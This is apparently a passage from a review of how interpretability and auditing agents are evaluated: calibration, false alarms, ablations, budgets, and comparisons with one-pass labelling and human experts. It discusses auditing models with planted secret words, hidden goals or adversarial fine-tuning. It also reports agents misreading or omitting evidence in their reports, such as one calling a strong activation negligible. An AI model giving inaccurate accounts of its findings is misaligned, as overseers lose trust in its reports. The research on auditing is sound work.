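Few studies have asked interpretability agents for their confidence. HyVE marks a hypothesis only as supported or refuted, and AuditBench gives no credit for knowing which of an agent's ten guesses is best. The closest evidence comes from activation oracles, which read a model's activations but don't run experiments. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on models with a planted secret word. The oracles named the right word in 22% to 43% of cases, but their confidence was almost always near 100%. Many wrong answers were words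 like "secret" or "password". Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 40% to 53%, where 50% is chance, and one oracle was on average more confident when it was wrong.

It worked much better to ask the same question 20 times and measure confidence by the share of answers that agreed, which gave an AUROC of 72% to 89%. For one model whose word was "blue", an oracle's own confidence rating had been 100% for both a right and a wrong answer. The share that agreed was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

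The same could work for an interpretability agent. At $0.40 a circuit, 20 HyVE runs with Gemini would cost about $8. But the runs may make the same mistake. Chan and Cotterell found that a model's candidate programs agreed with one another far more often than they were correct.

### False alarms on targets with nothing planted

Confidence matters even more when there may be nothing to find, but AuditBench always has something to find. Sheshadri and colleagues also didn't remove the quirks that Llama already had, so some of the investigator's guesses that were counted as wrong may be true.

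A model with nothing planted in it may still invent a goal when pressed to name one. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, found that 9% of the answers from an ordinary Llama model matched AuditBench's emotional-bonding behaviour and 6.5% matched its self-promotion behaviour. An agent that took such an answer as evidence of a planted goal would report a false positive.

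In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested their agent on harmless models as well as harmful ones. They found that it could detect just over half of the harmful models while rarely flagging a harmless one. Even a low rate of false alarms matters when harmful models are uncommon. If ten out of 1,000 models are harmful, an agent that detects half of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag about five harmful models and ten harmless ones.

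Measuring a low false alarm rate requires many clean models. The audit of saboteurs described earlier had only two, and an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all clean models would still have a one in four chance of clearing both. Testing about 60 clean models without a false alarm would be good evidence that the rate is below 5%.

Circuit testbeds already contain something close to an empty target. Most InterpBench transformers have attention heads with no assigned function, but AgenticInterpBench tests agents only on components that have one. Including some of the unassigned heads would show how often an agent invents a function for a head that does almost nothing.

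## How much do workflow, tools and experiment budget matter?

An agent's score depends on more than its backbone. The scaffold fixes the order of the steps, the tools determine which experiments are possible, and the budget limits how many the agent can run. The cleanest way to measure the effect of one of these is to change only that part and rerun the agent on the same targets.

### Removing a step from HyVE

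Khan and colleagues ran HyVE, their circuit-explaining agent, on all 84 circuits, both in full and in two reduced versions that each lack one stage. One skips the observation stage, so the agent makes its first guess without having looked at the component. The other skips the testing stage and goes straight from the first hypothesis to the final description.

| Backbone | Measure | Full | No observation | No validation |
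|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Correct task descriptions | 63% | 59% | 60% |
| | Description quality (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Correct task descriptions | 75% | 57% | 65% |
| | Description quality | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct task descriptions | 83% | 73% | 69% |
| | Description quality | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | Correct task descriptions | 25% | 23% | 24% |
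| | Description quality | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Every removal lowered task accuracy, by between 1 and 18 points. Qwen's losses mean very little, because one point is less than one circuit out of 84. GPT-5.4's losses are doubtful too, because its task accuracy had a standard deviation of 4 points when Khan and colleagues did three identical runs of the full HyVE on 31 of the circuits. The losses for Claude and Gemini are large enough to take seriously.

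Claude's performance dropped the most when it couldn't observe components first. Its validation plans were weaker than GPT-5.4's, so it may have caught fewer of its bad first guesses. GPT-5.4 described components just as well without observing them, but its role tags dropped from 74% correct to 66%, just above the 64% an agent can get without running any experiments.

### Why skipping the test can cost so little

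A test can improve an explanation only by refuting a wrong hypothesis, and it can do harm by refuting a right one. Let *q* be the share of first hypotheses that are right, *a* the chance that the test refutes a wrong one, *r* the chance that the replacement is right, and *b* the chance that the test refutes a right one. HyVE tells the agent to move away from a refuted claim, so assume that the replacement for a right hypothesis is always wrong. Then one round of testing changes the share of right explanations by

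(1 − *q*) × *a* × *r* − *q* × *b*.

Here are three invented agents, all with *q* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.5:

| Agent | *a* | *b* | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good tests, reliable code | 0.5 | 0.05 | +7 points |
| Good tests, code that often crashes | 0.5 | 0.15 | +1 point |
| Tests that rarely refute anything | 0.1 | 0.05 | −1 point |

GPT-5.4 probably resembles the second agent, since its plans were sound but its code was unreliable. Qwen is closer to the third. Its plans often tested something other than the hypothesis, and its code was much worse at this stage. 85% of Qwen's attempts finished without an error when only the observation stage ran code, compared with 46% when only the validation stage did.

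HyVE can also fall back on the input-output examples when it describes the task, which limits the drop in task accuracy. A small drop therefore shows that these particular tests seldom changed the answer, which is a weakness in the tests but doesn't justify omitting them. Khan and colleagues describe the version without validation as only a diagnostic, and insist on causal validation even when the first hypothesis is right.

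A fixed workflow also seems to make code more reliable. In the earlier comparison, 69% of Claude Code's runs finished without an error, compared with 94% of HyVE's runs with the same backbone.

### MAIA with fewer tools, and with a better one

MIT CSAIL made three changes to the tools of MAIA, its vision agent. One version could only retrieve exemplars, and another could only generate images. The third used a stronger image generator, DALL-E 3, in place of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The targets were real neurons, about 25 from each of three vision models, so there was no planted answer to score against. Instead, GPT-4 used the descriptions to write prompts for pictures that should activate the neuron and pictures that should not. A good description produces a wide gap between the average activations on the two sets:

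| Model | Exemplars only | Generated images only | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.53 − 1.54 = 1.99 | 3.56 − 1.33 = 2.23 | 4.64 − 1.53 = 3.11 |
| DINO | 1.48 − (−0.37) = 1.85 | 1.98 − (−0.23) = 2.21 | 1.88 − (−0.27) = 2.15 |
| CLIP | 2.34 − 1.90 = 0.44 | 3.62 − 1.75 = 1.87 | 4.34 − 1.90 = 2.44 |

Activations have a different scale in each model, so values can only be compared within a row. Generating images worked better than retrieving exemplars in all three models. The difference was largest in CLIP, where descriptions based on exemplars alone hardly separated the two sets of pictures. According to MIT CSAIL, neither reduced version matched the full agent on average. The paper's appendix doesn't list the full agent's scores on these neurons, so it's hard to judge how much each tool contributed.

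Using DALL-E 3 widened the gap in ResNet-152 and CLIP but not in DINO. MIT CSAIL concluded that MAIA might be limited more by the quality of its tools than by how well it uses them. That is plausible, given the image generator's known errors, but the gap widened in only two of the three models, and the sample of neurons in each was small. The scoring also relies on generated images, so if DALL-E 3 generated those too in the third condition, some of the gain would not come from MAIA.

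AuditBench supports the opposite conclusion. Its investigator gained from the black-box prompting tools only when a helper model wrote the prompts, so the investigator's skill was the bottleneck. Other results fit either explanation. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), agents predicted how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The tools may have provided nothing useful, or the agents may have failed to use what they provided.

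### Budgets in different currencies

Researchers limit agents in very different ways:

| Testbed or agent | Limit |
|---|---|
| CodeARC | 30 input-output pairs and two calls to the checker |
| SAIA | Ten rounds of experiments |
| HyVE | Three hypotheses per component and five attempts at running code per stage |
| AuditBench | 25,000 tokens written by the investigator, then ten guesses |

These limits can't be converted into one another. AuditBench's token limit excludes whatever the tools return, and one call to a scaffolded tool can run 100 prompts, with up to 128 tokens of response to each. A short request can therefore return up to 12,800 tokens of evidence. With the same token budget, an investigator that uses ordinary chat and spends 250 tokens on each message can send only 100 messages in the whole investigation.

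HyVE sets the same limits for every backbone, but Claude wrote about 35,000 tokens per circuit, GPT-5.4 about 28,000 and Gemini about 8,000. A cap of 25,000 tokens per circuit would have interrupted Claude and GPT-5.4 on a typical circuit, but not Gemini. Allowing only one attempt at running code would have affected GPT-5.4 most. Its code ran successfully on 52% of attempts, so nearly half of its stages would have produced no result. Five attempts would almost guarantee at least one program that runs if failures were independent, though they probably aren't.

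Counting experiments has the same problem. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, allowed 40 counted experiments per run. In 95 runs, the agent used all 40 experiments but less than a quarter of its computing budget, because it had chosen methods that needed less compute.

### What more time buys

*How good are slop-vestigators?* tests agents that investigate a body of data and report what they find, giving them different amounts of time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored 29% with 10 minutes, 38.8% with 30 minutes and 48.6% with two hours. The first 20 extra minutes added 9.8 points and the next 90 added another 9.8, so each extra minute added about half a point at first and about a tenth of a point later. Two other models, GPT-6 Astra and Muse Spark 1.3, did worse with two hours than with 30 minutes.

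Extra time can hurt if the agent uses it to pursue a bad idea. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) varied how much time and information agents had to estimate redshifts, an astronomy problem. With no extra information, more time lowered the average score from −0.43 to −0.71, which is consistent with agents following the wrong approach further. When the agents knew the interface, more time raised the score from −0.61 to −0.38. When they had the full protocol, more time made no difference because every run already reproduced the reference score.

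The number of experiments also seems to matter. *ACED-Bench* (2026) tests agents that run causal experiments, partly to find which controls will repair a simulated system. Raising the limit to 30 experiments increased Claude Opus 5.5's acceptance rate by 13 points. Cutting the limit to 8 lowered its rate of successful fixes by 13 points, although the drop was not quite statistically significant.

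Comparing runs that happened to use different amounts of a fixed budget gives weaker evidence. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, runs of the same agent and model tended to score higher when they used more computing (rank correlation 0.55), but this may be because an agent carries on for longer when its search is going well.

Evidence on extra rounds of revision is thinner than it looks. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built an agent that starts from a one-pass label for an SAE feature and revises it up to four times. They ranked the labels on seven measures and recorded which one came first:

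| Backbone | Features | Original label | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 200 | 20.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1,500 | 39.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |

With Claude and Gemini, the two stronger backbones, one of the four revised labels beat the original for about 80% of features. This is very close to what chance would produce if all five labels were equally good, since the original would then come first only 20% of the time. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando nevertheless take the result as consistent improvement. With GPT-4o mini, the original did better than a typical revision. Some revisions are clearly sharper, such as one that added that a feature responds to informal French. Comparing the original label directly with the final one would show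 how often revision sharpens a label.

More experiments didn't help much in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* either. Its agent averaged 14.2 tool calls and 4.5 rounds per component on circuits that people had already analysed, but it matched the human analyses only about as well as a system that answered in a single step.

Repeated runs are another way to use an experiment budget. Pooling them can produce a better answer, as when Anthropic raised its investigator's success rate from 13% to 42%. Averaging them only gives a steadier estimate of how well a single run does. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each AuditBench configuration 16 times per target. An agent with a true success rate of 50% would often succeed in anywhere from six to ten of those runs, so a small difference on one target means little. Across all 56 targets, the 896 runs reduce the margin of error to about 3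 points. Plain prefilling, user sampling and text completion all scored within 1 point of ordinary chat, which is too close to distinguish them from it.

### Making a fair comparison

Comparing two agents' workflows requires giving both agents the same targets, access and starting information. On FIND's concept modules, giving GPT-3.5 ten starter words improved performance more than replacing it with GPT-4 did. The underlying model also has to stay the same throughout each run. In *How good are slop-vestigators?*, two of Claude Opus 5's three 30-minute runs and all three of its two-hour runs switched to the older Opus 4.8 partway through.

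The budget should cover everything the agent triggers, including queries written by a helper model, but even then the choice of unit can favour one design. When *ACED-Bench* limited the rows of data agents could sample instead of the number of turns, the agent with a single prompt improved in eight of nine comparisons, by 7.3 points on average, while the other two designs improved less often. It's therefore better to report scores at several budgets and in more than one unit. For example, GPT-5.6-Sol beat GPT-6 Astra by 10 points with two hours, but had almost no lead, if any, with 30 minutes.

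The form of the answer also matters, including its length and the number of guesses allowed. When *How good are slop-vestigators?* asked for a longer report after the investigation ended, GPT-6 Astra's coverage of the findings rose by 6 points, twice as much as any other model's. It had left some of what it found out of the shorter report.

Researchers should also put equal effort into tuning each agent, using targets they exclude from the final scores. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of AuditBench's 56 models, and their published results include some of those 12, such as the model that argues against AI regulation.

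Finally, the comparison should include a simple program with the same budget. On *ACED-Bench*'s repair task, one such program ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with the outcome, then tries them in that order. It scored 51, compared with 53 for the best agent and 13 for choosing controls at random.

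## Do agents do better than one-pass labelling, and as well as human experts?

An agent's experiments should produce better explanations than one-pass labelling to justify the extra compute. Schwettmann and colleagues tested this on FIND's simulated modules by giving each backbone model the same task in three ways. The agent on its own chose every word it tried. The one-pass labeller described the module using only its outputs on ten supplied inputs. The combined version started with the same ten inputs and could then run experiments.

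### Ten supplied inputs or a free search

The table gives success rates as percentages, where guessing would score about 33%.

| Backbone | Concepts: agent alone | Concepts: one-pass | Concepts: both | Relations: agent alone | Relations: one-pass | Relations: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 34 | 54 | 58 | 46 | 45 | 42 |
| Llama-2-70B | 34 | 61 | 62 | 47 | 44 | 46 |
| GPT-3.5 | 39 | 81 | 88 | 37 | 64 | 68 |
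| GPT-4 | 56 | 89 | 89 | 78 | 74 | 92 |

On concepts, every backbone did much better by reading ten outputs than by running its own investigation. But those outputs came from the starter words described earlier, two of which were taken from a list that people had written for that module. The gap between 56% and 89% therefore mostly measures how well the backbones search for informative words.

The one-pass labeller and the combined version had the same ten inputs, so comparing them better shows what experiments add. Experiments didn't improve GPT-4's score on concepts but raised it by 18 points on relations. Two examples are probably enough to identify a concept more often than a relation. If a module returns "Europe" for both the Seine and the Danube, it might map rivers to their continents or only detect European rivers, and one query about the Nile would show which.

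The experiments may have been useful despite the tie on concepts, because scores on FIND's three-way choice depend little on how precise a description is. An agent that narrows "transport" to "road transport" scores higher only if one of the wrong options is a ship or a plane.

A labeller working on a real network would also start with exemplars, and collecting them doesn't require knowing the answer. A fair test therefore gives the agent exemplars too.

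### Revising the labels of SAE features

In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared an agent with one-pass labelling on SAE features from three language models. Both methods used GPT-5 and the same ten exemplars from Neuronpedia. The one-pass method wrote a label, while the agent started with four rival explanations and tested them. For each explanation, it wrote a sentence that should activate the feature if the explanation was right, measured the activation, and then accepted, revised or rejected the explanation.

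Han and colleagues scored the labels in two ways. For generative accuracy, a language model wrote new sentences from the label, and a sentence counted as a success if its activation reached half the highest activation among the exemplars. Predictive accuracy was the correlation, on held-out text, between the real activations and those a model predicted from the label. Across ten features in each of the 12 layers tested, the agent raised average generative accuracy from 0.30 to 0.59, but average predictive accuracy only from 0.64 to 0.71.

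The larger gain is on a task much like the agent's own tests, which also consist of writing sentences that should activate the feature. This task favours narrow labels. If a feature responds to all road vehicles, sentences written from the label "buses" will activate it every time, just as sequences made by "add two each time" always fitted Wason's rule. It is harder to raise predictive accuracy with a narrow label, because the label must also account for medium and low activations in the held-out text.

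Some of the narrowing was clearly right, though. For one feature, the one-pass label was English contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and concluded that it responds to "can't". Another feature responds to locks in program code, and the agent confirmed that "He turned the lock on the door" did not activate it. A labeller that sees only strong activations cannot learn either limit.

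InterpAgent, the label-revising agent of Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, adds a search stage that looks for features whose activations differ between groups of prompts, such as Spanish prompts and prompts in other languages. Another part of the system takes a feature and its one-pass label and proposes rival hypotheses. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls, runs them all, and revises the hypothesis based on its weakest scores.

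The system ranks the labels on seven measures and picks the one with the best average rank. Four of the measures come from a language model, which uses the label to pick out activating texts, judges whether highlighted words caused the activation, rates how well activating texts and controls fit the label, and gives the label an overall score. The fifth comes from a text-embedding model, which compares the label's meaning with the texts. The last two, a *t*-test and an effect size, reflect how far activations on the predicted prompts exceed those on the controls.

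Averaging ranks can hide a serious failure. One feature had the one-pass label "knowledge and understanding", mainly about technology. All four revisions added that the text was informal French, which was the feature's main trigger. But in the third revision's tests, the prompts predicted to activate the feature activated it less than the controls did, and this revision still ranked above the original. For a second feature, the original label, about medical research, beat all four revisions, which had accumulated details about pharmacology, geometry and Spanish word forms. The winning label, "coding snippets and equations", came from the search stage, and the system reported that the feature probably responds to more than one concept.

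Nobody planted an answer in these features, so a winning label may still be wrong. Even with the stronger backbones, revisions won only about as often as expected by chance. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando do show that revision is cheap in absolute terms. With GPT-4o mini, it took 13 calls and about 17,000 tokens per feature, compared with one call and 727 tokens for one-pass labelling. Revision cost 34 times as much, but still only $0.006 per feature. A stricter baseline would spend the same money on many one-pass labels and keep the best.

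Agents have also lost to methods that run no experiments. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), also known as *Beyond Top Activations*, compared labels for real neurons in two vision models. It estimated the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the labelled concept across the whole set of images, whereas most earlier studies with human raters had checked only whether a label matched the inputs that activated the neuron most. Linear Explanations, which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, did best overall, ahead of the labellers built on language models, including MAIA. The measure may favour Linear Explanations, because a weighted sum can describe weak activations as well as strong ones and MAIA's short label can't. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability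 Agents* only roughly matched a one-pass system on circuits that people had already analysed.

### Searching a dictionary of 131,072 features

Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, reversed the usual task by giving the agent a concept, such as Portuguese text or job postings, and asking it to find the SAE feature that best represented it. The agent searched a dictionary of 131,072 features at each of two layers of Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open Google model. The 20 tasks covered 17 concepts, three of which appeared at both layers.

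The agent could submit up to 64 texts at a time, and the tool returned the most active features or measured a list of candidates. The agent had an hour to choose one feature and could use the tool any number of times. Tan and colleagues compared its choice with an "expert" feature for the same task, using texts the agent hadn't seen.

The three scores were

rank = 100 × 2*r*ₑ / (*r* + *r*ₑ);
selectivity = 100 × max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1);
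steering = 100 × max(0, (*T* − *T*₀) / 4).

*r* is the average rank of the agent's feature among all features, sorted by activation on text that expresses the concept, and *r*ₑ is the same for the expert feature. The AUROC measures how well activation separates that text from controls, including near misses such as English sentences about Portuguese. For steering, GPT-4o rated how strongly the concept appeared in the model's answers, from 0 to 4. *T* is the average rating when the evaluator adds the chosen feature's direction to the activations, and *T*₀ is the higher of the ratings without steering and with a random direction added.

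| | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert feature | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

Kimi K3 came first of the ten agents and Luna last. The best agents scored close to the expert features on selectivity but only about half as high on steering. Tan and colleagues interpret this as a weakness in causal validation. That seems unfair, because the agents' tool reported only activations and ranks, so they couldn't test which candidates worked for steering the model.

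The agents' choices also varied from run to run. Depending on the agent, all three runs chose the same feature in only 20% to 55% of tasks. Picking Grok's best run on each task after seeing the scores would have raised its steering average from 31.5 to 46.0. So Grok often found a feature that steered well, but didn't find it reliably.

### Good experiments, wrong readings

The logs contain some well-designed tests. While looking for a feature about cats, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate that scored 32.9 on a sentence about a pet cat. Opus 5 then tested the candidate on "Copycat killer", which scored 44.0, and "Catalytic converter", which scored 24.5. The candidate was responding to the letters "cat", so Opus 5 rejected it. The feature it chose instead scored 31.0 on the sentence about a pet cat, 1.3 on "Copycat killer" and zero on "Catalytic converter".

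On Portuguese, Opus 5 designed an equally good test but ignored the result. It wrote the same passage about a trip to the bakery in three languages, and its candidate feature scored 3.8 on the Portuguese version, 1.2 on the Spanish and 4.5 on the English. A feature for Portuguese shouldn't respond most strongly to English, but Opus 5 submitted this one, which got a steering score of zero and an overall score of 13.9. Kimi K3 ran a similar comparison with a trip to the market. Its candidate, which was the expert feature, scored 26.3 in Portuguese, 1.8 in Spanish and zero in English.

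GLM-5.2 made the same kind of mistake with reports of clinical symptoms. To test whether a candidate responded to the style of medical notes, it wrote a patient history with no symptoms. The candidate scored 70.3 on this text, but GLM-5.2 called the response negligible in its report and submitted the feature. When the evaluator steered Gemma with the feature and asked for a two-sentence introduction, Gemma answered as a 32-year-old man with hypertension and diabetes.

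More searching wouldn't have prevented these errors, since the evidence was already in the results. Across the ten agents, the amount of searching had little to do with success. Kimi K3 wrote an average of 39 texts per task and came first, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 115 and came seventh. GLM-5.2 wrote the fewest, 33, and came ninth.

### The expert in the benchmark isn't a person

The expert score of 85.6 comes from features that people had selected in advance, so it doesn't show what a researcher would achieve in an hour with the same tool. The cat feature is a public steering preset from Neuronpedia. For the other concepts, Tan and colleagues describe a procedure that retrieved candidates with 12 texts and checked them on another 20, which were the benchmark's own evaluation texts. The agents never saw those texts, so the expert features have an advantage on selectivity. Their rank score is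 also 100 by definition.

The expert features are also not always the best available. For property listings, the expert feature had a steering score of 39, while two features chosen by agents scored 90 and 94. GPT-4o judged 33% of the answers from one of the agents' features and 53% from the other to be broken or badly repetitive. But the answers from both followed the user's instructions slightly more closely than those from the expert feature.

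Sol's choice for Portuguese shows how much the overall score depends on agreeing with the reference. Its feature separated Portuguese from the controls perfectly and steered slightly better than the expert's, with 88.8 against 85.0. Its average position was 643rd, which is within the top half of one percent of the dictionary. The expert feature's was 13th, so Sol's rank score was

100 × (2 × 13) / (643 + 13) = 4.0,

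and its overall score was 64, compared with 95 for the expert. Whether that is the worse feature depends on what someone wants it for.

### What a fair comparison with people needs

A fair comparison would give people and agents the same planted targets, tools and starting information. MIT CSAIL came closest when it gave eight researchers MAIA's tools and asked outside judges to choose between descriptions of artificial neurons. The result was close to a tie. Other comparisons lack at least one of these conditions. Schwettmann and colleagues recruited people to mark descriptions of FIND's functions, but not to investigate the functions themselves. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* uses six published circuit analyses as its human standard, so it compares its agent with finished research. In Anthropic's hidden-goal exercise, three of four human teams succeeded, compared with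 13% of single automated runs, but a team's work and a single run involve very different amounts of effort.

The information a system starts with matters as much here as it did in FIND. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran their search on a small transformer in which other researchers had manually identified four neurons that help it close quotation marks in Python code. The search found two of the four in under two minutes, compared with the roughly one researcher-day that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate the manual analysis took. But they had already sorted the prompts into 16 types of syntax, with single-quoted and double-quoted strings as separate types. This gave the system the distinction to look for, and it missed a neuron that responds to both kinds of quotation mark. The manual analysis also covered how the neurons contribute to the task, which takes longer than listing them.

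A fair limit is hard to set when comparing agents with human experts. An agent can run a hundred queries while a person is writing one, so a time limit favours the agent and a query limit favours the person. Researchers can compare them on equal numbers of queries to learn who designs better experiments, or on equal cost to learn which is the better use of a budget.

The markers shouldn't know who wrote an explanation, and someone may have to put all the explanations into the same format so that the style doesn't reveal the writer. Markers also make mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues found that online raters were wrong about 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as lizards. If a concept appears in one of 100 images, a single rater will wrongly report it in about 13 of the other 99. They therefore combine several ratings using Bayes' rule. With a 1% starting probability and a 13% error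 rate, one "yes" raises the probability that the concept is present to only 6%. Two raise it to 31%, and three to 75%.

The main obstacle is probably the size of the study. Suppose human experts explain 60% of targets correctly and an agent explains 70%. If they work on different targets, a study needs about 350 targets for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At an hour per target, the experts would need 350 hours. Giving the experts and the agent the same targets would reduce the number needed, but probably not to the 21 or so neurons that MIT CSAIL's researchers described.

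## How are agents tested on real networks, where no answer was planted?

When a network has no planted answer, researchers need another way to check an agent's findings. Some compare the agent's explanations with ones that people have already published, much as *SAEScientist-Bench* compared agents' features with ones chosen in advance. Others test whether the components an agent groups together are interchangeable. Others ask the agent to predict the result of an experiment on the network, then compare the prediction with the measured result.

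### Repeating published work

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay and colleagues used six circuits that people had analysed by hand, in models from GPT-2 Small to LLaMA-7B. One circuit completes three-letter acronyms, and another tracks which object is in which box. The best known is the indirect-object circuit mentioned earlier, which completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

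The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1 and studied one attention head or MLP layer at a time. It could look at attention patterns, apply the logit lens and patch activations. After each round of results, it wrote two to five hypotheses and designed experiments to choose between them. The system then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 compared the system's descriptions with the published ones.

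In one printed run, the agent studied head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. The published analysis calls this head a "name mover" because it copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. The agent saw that at the final "to", the head put 81% to 87% of its attention on the person who wasn't giving anything. The agent then replaced the giving verb with phrases like "talked to", changed the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head identifies the human recipient of an action.

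This is close to the published account but attributes too much to one head. In the published circuit, earlier heads detect the repeated name and steer the name movers away from it. An agent that studies heads one at a time can easily miss that the task is split across several heads.

On the six circuits, the agent's explanations came close to the human ones, but so did those of a one-pass system. Either the agent's extra experiments added little, or a comparison with published answers couldn't measure what they added.

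### Doubtful answers and remembered ones

The published answers aren't always right. One head labeled "previous-token" in the literature attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this accurately could lose marks for it.

The box-tracking circuit has a larger problem of this kind. Its published analysis describes 40 heads as "value fetchers", which find the object in the box that the prompt asks about and copy it to the end. Haklay and colleagues checked these heads on 500 examples. Only 12 of the 40 attended most to the correct object in at least half of the examples, and one did in only 2%. For five heads, the logit lens gave an object from the wrong box more than half the time. One description clearly doesn't fit all 40 heads, although a head can help with the task without attending most to the correct object.

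The backbone's training data may also have included the answers. Haklay and colleagues prompted Claude to describe the indirect-object circuit without running experiments or searching the web. It listed all three name movers and all four heads that steer them, with the correct layer and head numbers. GPT-5, the judge, also reproduced parts of the circuit, though less accurately.

The agent's work gave little sign that it was recalling published answers. Claude never said that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the published terms. It also got some components wrong, despite having the answers in memory. In other cases it may have guessed well. For example, it said it didn't know the box-tracking circuit, but when asked how one might work, it proposed steps broadly like the published ones.

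To find out how much the systems relied on evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results of the experiments. For the logit lens, they shuffled the probabilities among the tokens at random. They then showed each system a mixture,

shown result = (1 − *α*) × real result + *α* × shuffled result,

where *α* is 0 for the real result and 1 for pure noise. They ran both systems on the indirect-object circuit at seven values of *α*, three times each. Accuracy hardly changed up to *α* = 0.7 and then fell substantially.

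The fall shows that both systems used the evidence to some extent. The prompt named the head and showed the task, so a system that only repeated the published answer would have done equally well when given pure noise.

The flat part may mean that Claude filled the gaps from memory as the evidence got worse, or that the evidence was still readable. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9, and the shuffle moves this 0.9 to "Tuesday". At *α* = 0.6, the agent sees about 0.54 for "Tuesday" and 0.36 for "Mary". The wrong word comes first, but only "Mary" appears in the prompt. On other prompts, the shuffle would promote other unrelated words, while the recipient's name would stay near the top. An agent that had never read the paper could probably still see the pattern.

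A better way to separate these explanations would be to give the agent real results from the wrong head. If all its experiments on head 9 secretly ran on another head, an agent working from memory would still describe a name mover, while one working from evidence would describe what the other head does.

### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also tried a measure that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's behaviour.

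An attention head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to and another that determines what it writes to the residual stream, and the two can be swapped separately. Testing both is useful because some heads differ in only one of them. For example, the indirect-object circuit has "negative name movers", which resemble the name movers but lower the probability of the name they attend to.

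After each swap, the researchers compared the model's next-token probabilities with the original ones, using a measure called the Jensen–Shannon distance. It is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The distance between heads *h*₁ and *h*₂ is

*D*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ (*d*₁ + *d*₂),

where *d*₁ is the change from swapping the attention weights and *d*₂ the change from swapping the writing weights. Haklay and colleagues ran the swaps on 40 examples of each task.

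They then scored each grouping of heads with the silhouette score. For a single head, this is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is its average distance to the other heads in its group and *b* is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.3, *s* is 0.67, so the head fits its group well. If the distances are the other way round, *s* is −0.67 and the head seems to belong elsewhere. The table gives averages over all the heads in a circuit.

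| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent: average | Agent: best run | One-pass: average | One-pass: best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
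| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

The sixth circuit, which compares years, isn't in the table, probably because its published analysis puts all the attention heads in one group, leaving no other group to compare them with.

The published groups scored higher than the agent's average on every circuit, although the margin on coloured objects was only 0.01. Both automated systems beat random groupings. Neither was consistently better than the other, and most differences between them were smaller than the variation between runs.

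Computing the score doesn't require an answer key, so a researcher can run an agent several times and keep the most coherent grouping. On acronyms, the best runs scored higher than the published groups, but with only eight heads in that circuit, moving one can change the score a lot. Higher-scoring groupings tended to agree better with the published ones on four of the five circuits, with rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.74. On Pythia the correlation was 0.03, so choosing the most coherent grouping there wouldn't have improved agreement.

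The measure tests how an agent groups heads, not how it describes them. An agent could put the three name movers together, call them "colour detectors" and still get a perfect score. Two heads that barely affect the output will also look interchangeable, whatever each computes. And swapping heads between distant layers might disrupt them even if they do the same job, if the layers store information in different forms. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept.

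### Turning odd behaviour into measured outcomes

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen and other Anthropic researchers use a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to look for strange behaviour in ordinary language models and measure what changes it.

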